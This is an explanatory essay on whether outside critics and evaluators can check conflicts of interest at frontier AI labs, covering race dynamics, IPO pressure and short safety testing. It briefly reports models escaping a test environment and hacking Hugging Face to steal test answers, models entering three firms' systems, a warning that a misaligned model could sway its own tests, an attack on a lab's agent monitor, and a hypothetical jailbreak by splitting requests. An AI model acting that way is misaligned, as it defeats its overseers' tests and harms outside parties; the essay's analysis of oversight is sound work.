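# Can outside critics manage the conflicts of interest at frontier AI labs?

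## What is the conflict, and what are outsiders asked to do?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab tests its own models for danger and decides whether they are safe enough to release, and each stands to gain by releasing them. On 25 May 2026, Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its research on what happens inside AI models, spoke about this conflict of interest in front of Pope Leo XIV. He was at the Vatican for the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on AI.

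In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), a speech published by Anthropic, Olah listed the pressures on every frontier lab, including Anthropic. A lab has to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier. It also faces geopolitical pressure, which Olah did not explain, and its people feel "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". Olah believed that many people in the labs sincerely want to do the right thing, but that the incentives will influence them anyway. He gave no examples; the evidence for these pressures comes from how labs have handled releases.

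So Olah asked for critics who stand outside those incentives, pay close attention and will say hard things. (In Anthropic's text, he also asks them to "insist on safety", a phrase missing from the copy the Vatican posted, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026).) Near the end he asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". These are different jobs, because a moral voice needs independence above all, while a critic who tells a lab it is failing has to know what the lab is doing.

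Olah had a large stake of his own. *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put his fortune at just under $8 billion and reported that a recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The week after the speech, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered…* treated the speech as a reply to the US government, which Anthropic had been fighting all spring, and observed that Olah, like the encyclical, named no policies. A call for scrutiny is good publicity for a company that markets itself on safety. That is a reason to look closely at what Anthropic lets outsiders do, but it hardly counts against the argument, because if the argument is right, people in Olah's position will have mixed motives.

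### A description of a situation

The problem Olah described is a conflict of interest, which has a long literature, much of it about doctors who take money from drug companies. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) gives the definition that many writers on medicine now use. Someone has a conflict of interest when the circumstances are reasonably believed to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional work, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. The secondary interest is usually money, though it can also be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Thompson sees nothing wrong with wanting these things within limits, but objects when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

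For a lab about to release a model, the primary interest is judging correctly whether the model is safe. Revenue, a lead over rivals and the staff's pride in their work are secondary interests.

On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone's judgment. When money does sway someone's judgment, Thompson says, the offence is a different one, perhaps negligence or scientific misconduct. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee that included Thompson, calls the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Saying that Anthropic or OpenAI has a conflict of interest therefore describes how the company is set up and doesn't imply that anyone there is dishonest.

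People still tend to hear an accusation and answer that they are honest. Fung and Thompson (2024) study the mistakes that officials and the public make about such conflicts in *Conflict of interest in government*. They call this reply the "honesty claim", according to the Ash Center's summary of their article, *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*. The claim fails because outsiders cannot check it. Nobody can see how much weight a motive had in a decision, an inquiry thorough enough to find out would be badly intrusive, and the people who decide do not always know their own motives. Olah, an insider, concedes the same point in the remark about sincerity.

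A better reply is "judge my decision, and leave my finances out of it". Thompson answers that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may be able to only after the damage is done. Both points apply to AI. Very few users could check a lab's safety case for a new model, and the experts who could may not see the evidence until the model is on sale.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define a conflict of interest. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that Thompson's wording has encouraged others to count every source of bias, even a scientist's attachment to a theory, and that a term this broad is useless for regulation. Rodwin prefers the older legal test, which requires both an obligation to serve someone or perform a role and an incentive or rival loyalty that conflicts with that obligation.

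Labs meet that stricter test better than one might expect. Their obligation comes at least partly from their own promises. According to *Updates*, the news page of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, eight companies had published a safety framework by February 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a lab's rules for which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. As for the incentive, frontier labs evaluate models that they also earn income from, just as the institution in Rodwin's own example of a conflict evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sale.

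Olah's other pressures fit less neatly. Thompson and the National Academies both grant that pride and ambition can bias judgement, but they concentrate on money because it can be counted, not because it corrupts more. Geopolitics is different because a lab may believe that staying ahead of a rival country's labs is itself a way to keep the world safe. It would then say that it faces two duties rather than a conflict of interest. But the lab profits from accepting that argument, so it is a poor judge of whether the argument is right.

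Conflicts also come in degrees. In Thompson's scheme, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the decider has more discretion. The conflict is more serious when more people bear the consequences and fewer independent reviewers can hold the decider to account. A frontier lab rates high on almost all of these factors. The sums are enormous, and the relationship could not be closer, since the judge and the seller are the same company. Methods for testing AI are still young, so a lab has a lot of discretion in choosing tests and interpreting the results. Accountability is the factor outsiders can change, though the National Academies add that the reviewers must have no conflicts of their own.

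### Removing, managing and disclosing

Thompson names three remedies: prohibition, management and disclosure.

Prohibition removes the conflict by keeping the person with the stake out of the decision. At a frontier lab, someone who gains nothing from a model's release would have to decide whether to release it, and that person would need to understand the model about as well as its makers do. Medicine has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Thompson allows that a scientist who holds the patent on a new treatment may have to help design its trial, because no one else knows enough.

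Managing a conflict of interest means leaving the conflicted party in place and adding checks. A doctor who holds shares might sell them, put them in a blind trust, or let a colleague with no stake obtain the patients' consent. An institution can set up an independent oversight body, which is the remedy most like outside scrutiny of AI labs. Thompson warns that without sustained and independent oversight, management "turns into simply permitting". An occasional review by a friendly party would leave a lab's conflict unchanged and make it look respectable.

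Disclosure only tells people that the conflict exists so that they can allow for it, and often they can't. Patients may not know what a doctor's consulting fee implies, or may have no other doctor to go to, and some trust the doctor more after hearing about the fee. Olah's speech was an unusually frank disclosure. Someone who heard it knows that Anthropic's judgement is under pressure but has no way to correct for that, and may well come away thinking better of Anthropic.

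Rodwin explains that the law sometimes lets a fiduciary, someone entrusted with another person's affairs, go ahead despite a conflict of interest if they disclose it fully and the other person consents. The law allows this when the activity is valuable and the other person can protect themselves. A lab's customers can perhaps be said to consent, but the people who would suffer if a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers have not consented.

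Fung and Thompson call conflict of interest a "chronic condition" that must be identified and managed because it will not go away. They also warn against managing it too strictly, and cite an economist who was barred from working on student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, still had student debt. The warning applies to critics as much as to labs, because a rule excluding everyone with any tie to the AI industry would exclude most of the people who understand the models.

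### Who the outsiders are

An outside critic is anyone who publicly judges a lab's conduct and is not employed or owned by that lab. These critics have very different powers.

Moral critics, such as churches and philosophers, can say what AI ought to be for. Olah put three questions to the Catholic Church: how to share the gains from AI with poor countries, what a good life looks like for people and families once AI is everywhere, and what the models are. A church can draw on its own traditions to press the first two questions, but it depends heavily on the labs for the third. Olah told his audience that researchers keep finding internal states in the models that work like human joy or fear, and the research he described came from his own team at Anthropic.

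Journalists and campaigners seldom test a model, but they can publicize facts a lab would rather not mention. The size of Olah's fortune is a small example. The speech leaves it out, and knowing it changes how a reader interprets the speech.

Evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In the second half of 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed parts of an Anthropic risk report, which is a lab's written argument that the danger from its models is acceptable. In the same period, METR and a researcher from another group spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which *About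 Apollo* describes as AI systems covertly pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds automated tools that other people can use to examine AI systems. An evaluator's funding affects its independence. METR is funded by donations, while Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and has its own monitoring product.

An auditor is an evaluator with the narrower task of checking a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and giving a verdict, as an accountant does with a company's books. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to argue for such audits of frontier labs. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the idea is that AI companies should not evaluate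 their own work.

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release and has a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, using the vocabulary of a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The centre's job also includes serving as industry's main point of contact in the US government.

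### Four links

For any of these outsiders to constrain a lab, four things have to happen. First, the outsider needs access to the model, documents or people that would reveal a problem. Second, it has to reach a finding, which also takes time and skill. Third, someone has to publish the finding in a form that people outside the lab can read and use. Fourth, someone such as a regulator, a customer, an investor or the lab's own staff has to make it harder for the lab to carry on as before.

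Larkspur, a hypothetical lab, plans to release a model. The model refuses to help anyone break into a hospital's computer network, but it will help if the person splits the request into twenty innocent-looking steps. If all goes well, an evaluator gets the model three weeks before the release and discovers the weakness in the second week. The evaluator publishes a report that the safeguard fails, without explaining how to bypass it. Two hospital chains tell Larkspur that they will not sign contracts until it fixes the model, and Larkspur postpones the launch.

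Now suppose the evaluator gets the model on Friday with everyone else. It finds the same weakness two weeks later, after others have had two weeks to exploit it. Suppose instead that it gets early access for only three days and tries only whole requests. It truthfully reports that it found no problem, and Larkspur quotes the report in its launch announcement, which leaves the hospitals worse off than if nobody had tested the model. Or the evaluator finds the weakness, but its contract lets Larkspur remove confidential passages, and Larkspur removes the passage describing it. Or the report appears in full and newspapers cover it, but no customer or official acts, and the launch goes ahead on Friday.

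Publication is necessary because if the evaluator reports a fault only in private, Larkspur, which wants to launch, decides whether to fix it. Larkspur probably would fix a fault that takes an afternoon to repair. But if the repair meant missing the launch, Larkspur could decide against it, and nobody outside would know there had been a decision to make.

The outsiders described above each tend to hold one or two of the links. Journalists can publish but rely on someone else's access. Evaluators can reach findings about an unreleased model only if the lab gives them access. Even the American centre, which is part of a government that can impose consequences, sees models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

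## What pushes AI labs to ship before they are sure?

Olah named the pressures on frontier labs but did not show how any of them affects a decision. They usually affect decisions that are not openly framed as a choice between safety and money, such as whether three weeks of tests are enough or the lab should run them for three months. Revenue, rivals and pride are all reasons to stop at three weeks.

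### Investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 each in the offering, opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Olah stood with the other founders at the opening bell.

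A stock market listing ties releases more closely to money because investors see the results every quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, and growth had become the main question for some investors, as Dina (2026) reported on the day of the listing in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown partly on the products, because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, the company needs to release a better model soon to recover from a bad quarter, and a safety team that asks for another month of tests is in effect asking it to report a second one.

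Large spending commitments also make it hard for a lab to delay releasing a finished model. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations, and analysts warned in PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) that these are fixed while its revenue is not.

However, shareholders cannot just order Anthropic to launch. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, intended to be financially disinterested, that elects most of the board, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Outside investors therefore put pressure on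 the company mainly through the share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise money and how rich its staff are. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock less because of the public-benefit duty, but the first day's trading showed little sign of this.

OpenAI is still private. In January 2026 it was reportedly racing to list before Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). It filed draft paperwork confidentially in June, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026. He told Fortune that the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety", and that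 OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

An earlier explanation for the IPO delay is less flattering. In June the New York Times reported that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, when private investors had last valued the company at $730 billion. That demand appeared to be the main reason for the delay, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Both explanations may be true. Either way, Altman conceded that a listed company would find it harder to slow down. OpenAI had hinted at this when it filed its paperwork, saying that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

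### Staff shares and personal ambition

Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The value of the other 90% still depends on how well the next models sell. Some of the staff who hold those shares presumably run the safety tests. If one of them finds a fault a week before a launch, reporting it would cost that person and every colleague money. No one has published evidence that an employee of a frontier lab hid a result to protect the share price, but under Thompson's definition a conflict of interest exists even if no one has.

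In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of developing ever more capable systems irresponsibly. According to the newsletter The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and still thought the safety work there was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving forward. Olah told the Vatican something similar.

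Personal ambition is the hardest pressure to document, and it need not be selfish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and wrote that he feels the urgency personally. Someone with that belief would expect people to die because of each extra month of testing. The motive is admirable, but it still pushes toward early release. Few people can overrule it, judging by Mowshowitz's conclusion from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

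### Two labs and a launch date

Rivalry turns these pressures into a trap, as a small game shows. Larkspur, the hypothetical lab from earlier, has a competitor called Kestrel. Each has a model nearly ready and can either test it for longer or ship early. The numbers stand for everything a lab cares about, such as profit, customers and prestige, with Larkspur's payoff listed first.

| | Kestrel tests longer | Kestrel ships early |
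|---|---|---|
| Larkspur tests longer | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Larkspur ships early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Kestrel tests longer, Larkspur gets 3 points if it does the same and 4 if it ships early and takes the customers. If Kestrel ships early, Larkspur gets 1 if it keeps testing and arrives late, and 2 if it ships early too. Larkspur therefore gets one more point by shipping early, whatever Kestrel does. Kestrel's managers can reason the same way, so both labs ship early and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

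The table does not include harm to the public, such as an attacker breaking into a hospital's network with the help of a badly tested model. If each early release does 5 points of expected harm to the public, the total for the labs and the public together is 6 when both labs wait, 0 when one ships early, and −6 when both do. The labs still ship early because neither lab's payoff includes that harm.

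A penalty that falls on the lab itself would change its decision. If a lab lost 1.5 points in fines or contracts by shipping early, it would do better by waiting, whether its rival was patient (3 points instead of 2.5) or hasty (1 instead of 0.5). The penalty can be much smaller than the harm, because it only has to exceed what the lab gains by shipping early, which is 1 point here.

A promise between the labs is not enough, because each does best by breaking a promise that the other keeps. Real labs compete over many launches, which helps, since a lab that cheats on one launch can expect retaliation on the next. But this works only if each lab can see whether the other did the tests.

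The numbers are also open to dispute. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. If customers punished haste, so that a lab got 2 for shipping early and 3 for waiting whatever its rival did, each lab would always do better by waiting. Outside critics would then only need to tell customers which lab had waited. But Amodei writes in his own essay that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and that limits on the pace of progress need agreement across the industry, which counts against these alternative numbers.

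*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first appeared in 2013 and describes a more elaborate model, in which the racers do suffer from a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Winning safely is worth 1, and watching a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the teams mind losing to each other.

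Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind only if *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that limit is 0.2, which means a four-in-five chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5.

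So teams still race even when their payoffs include the harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that teams take more risk the more they know about one another's capabilities. This complicates the case for having outsiders publish more, because an evaluator who reveals that two labs are almost equally capable could, in this model, make both of them hurry. But the teams in the model cannot make deals, and real labs would need information about each other to enforce one.

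Real labs behave at least somewhat like those in the table. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### Rival states

A lab can make the same argument about countries. Amodei writes that declining to build the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a release meeting, this argument makes delay look like it helps China. No one there can test it, because it depends on how far behind the Chinese labs are and what the Chinese government would do with a lead.

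Governments also press labs directly, though not always to move faster. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Other labs could see that refusing a government customer might bring similar treatment.

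But in June the same government was seeking tighter controls over the rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Business Today's *OpenAI may delay IPO to 2027 as Sam Altman holds firm* (2026). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to a newsletter essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The essay argues that outsiders can't easily tell such an order from a lab's own decision to pause, because the models become unavailable either way.

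### Short tests and late documents

The best-known report of hurried testing is *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle in the Financial Times in April 2025, which drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Staff and outside testers were getting days to evaluate new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months to evaluate it. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which was about to launch. Others complained that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model and then released a different one.

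OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance of speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can grade, but it helps less with faults like the one Larkspur's evaluator found in its second week, which a person discovers by trying odd things for a long time.

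A year earlier, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024, and invited staff to the launch party before the tests were done. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Safety documents have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, which reports a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Dan Hendrycks,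 who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

These replies may all be accurate, but for several weeks the public was using a model when only its seller had seen the test evidence. In each case the seller decided which label ("experimental", "not frontier") excused the delay. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were bad or that no one ran them.

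Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 model, that its engineers had used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested it. The company added that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could use this kind of access to influence its own test results. It did not think this had happened. Still, the disclosure is unusually direct evidence that time pressure changed how a lab ran its tests.

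The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more serious allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI released that day. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said that under OpenAI's safety framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, that OpenAI had not applied them, and that this broke a new California law requiring labs to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Whoever is right, OpenAI was interpreting its own rule when one of the two readings would have made the launch harder.

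### Rules that depend on rivals

Some AI labs' safety frameworks make allowances for competitive pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision in a footnote. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate protection, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small, so it might lower its own safeguards while acknowledging the danger and pressing the US government to act.

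In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to stopping the training of more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other labs from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer includes the promise to stop in the first group. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

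Kaplan's reasoning is respectable. If the careful lab drops out, the careless ones set the pace and the public may be worse off. But if both labs in the game above adopted the same clause, Larkspur and Kestrel could each relax its rules because the other had. Each would be telling the truth about the other, and neither would have a reason to wait. The clause also lets each lab judge how dangerous its competitor is, and each profits from overestimating that danger.

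### Releases that labs held back

Labs sometimes hold models back despite these pressures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at hacking. Selected organisations got access to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reports that Anthropic had not publicly judged a model too risky for release before. The company was reportedly preparing for its IPO at the time, when a new product would have been especially welcome. Nolan also thought that the decision could benefit Anthropic in the long run.

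The strict restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The system may have worked as intended, since the company used the delay to build protections. But a lab could also expect a rival to catch up in about two months, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required a year's delay.

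OpenAI's restraint in 2026 was less complete. It delayed outside developers' full access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the hacking risk, but sold the model to its own subscribers from the first day. In September Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, and told Fortune that the company had discussed pausing when models reach new levels of capability.

Labs also have a commercial reason for caution, because accidents can be expensive. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. But the threat of financial loss works badly as a deterrent to the worst accidents, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, and other people bear the rest of the damage. A lab therefore has good reason to prevent an accident that would cost it $10 billion,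 but too little additional reason to prevent one that would cost the world $10 trillion.

The accidents so far have done little financial damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found a similar failure from months before, when a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three other firms. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of both incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them (Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for outside verification). Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.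 Four months after these disclosures, investors bought into Anthropic's IPO, the largest in history.

### The September calls to slow down

Amodei drew a graver lesson from the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, labs would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

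Altman and Musk backed the call within a day, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Even a hostile editorial, the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), counted Google's AI lab among the supporters. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

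The two-lab game predicts something close to this. Each lab would prefer everyone waiting to everyone rushing, so all of them can sincerely ask for a slowdown, but none will go first. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was letting the evaluators in. Limits on the pace of progress would have to wait for the rest of the industry, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

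Eight weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts that finding with Amodei's essay. The contrast is a little unfair, because METR's data ran from mid-August to late October and its comparison was with the previous year, so it cannot show whether the essay changed anything. METR also cautioned that it might be overstating the acceleration, because messier tasks are harder to measure. The finding does show how fast Anthropic was moving while its chief executive called for a slowdown.

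### Do labs profit from alarm?

Many people suspect the opposite of what Olah described. They think the labs exaggerate danger because alarm is good for business, rather than hide it to sell products.

Some critics see AI labs' warnings as advertising, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling customers how powerful it is. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They're Finding "Unsettling" Things*, accused Anthropic of wanting to have it both ways by building what it calls dangerous while sending delegations to ask for oversight. Other critics say that regulation would favor the leading labs. Safety rules cost money to follow, which a trillion-dollar company can afford more easily than a start-up, and a limit on the pace of progress tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,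 observed that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf agreed with him about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

Amodei mentions in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to its own advantage. The best reply is to look at how the warnings have hurt the company. Anthropic lost federal business over its limits on military use. In its prospectus, it told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The State of AI adds that talk of extinction used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that a company can be liable for what it tells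 investors in a prospectus. There is also outside evidence in the Mythos case. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public record by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in finding them.

That reply is a better defense against the charge that labs invent dangers than against the charge that they propose rules convenient to themselves. A lab can believe its own warning and still prefer the remedy that suits it. The proposals differ in whom they would hurt. Letting evaluators in exposes Anthropic's own secrets first, and Amodei offered to do it before anyone else had to. A cap on the speed of progress, agreed on while Anthropic leads, would hurt Anthropic much less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up.

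## Why not rely on the labs' own checks?

Outside evaluators would add to checks the labs already have. Every frontier lab employs safety researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also set up bodies meant to put safety ahead of profit. The argument for adding outside evaluators is that these checks are not enough.

1. Interests can bend people's judgement without their noticing.
2. People whose judgement is bent in this way cannot reliably correct it by trying harder or by admitting the interest.
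3. The people inside a lab share its interests.
4. Therefore at least one check on the lab has to come from people who do not share them.

Researchers have tested the claims about judgement by studying students and auditors, but not AI lab staff. Whether insiders share a lab's interests depends on how the lab is organised, and the boards and trusts exist partly to ensure that some insiders don't.

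### Bias without dishonesty

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they bargained. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned money or course credit for a close guess. Even so, among the pairs who got no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. About a third of those pairs never settled.

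Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute such gaps to people evaluating information selectively. In an earlier version of the experiment, students who learned which side they were on only after reading the file settled more often than those who knew beforehand. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that version and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They called the replication successful, although their own statistical analysis leaned towards no effect. The effect on settlements is therefore less certain than the original work suggested.

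The evidence that a role changes people's predictions is stronger. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading as a classroom exercise. The students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the judge. Afterwards, Spamann asked them which side would actually win. More than half of those who had argued for the government picked the government, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case, and they gained nothing from either answer.

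Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe how such conflicts can gradually corrupt professionals, a process they call "moral seduction". An auditor lets a client's borderline accounting pass one year, then has to justify that decision the next year, when the client goes a little further. By the fourth year the two are covering up together, although the auditor never set out to be corrupt. A lab that tested one model for three weeks and launched it without an accident might find it similarly awkward to decide that the next one needs three months.

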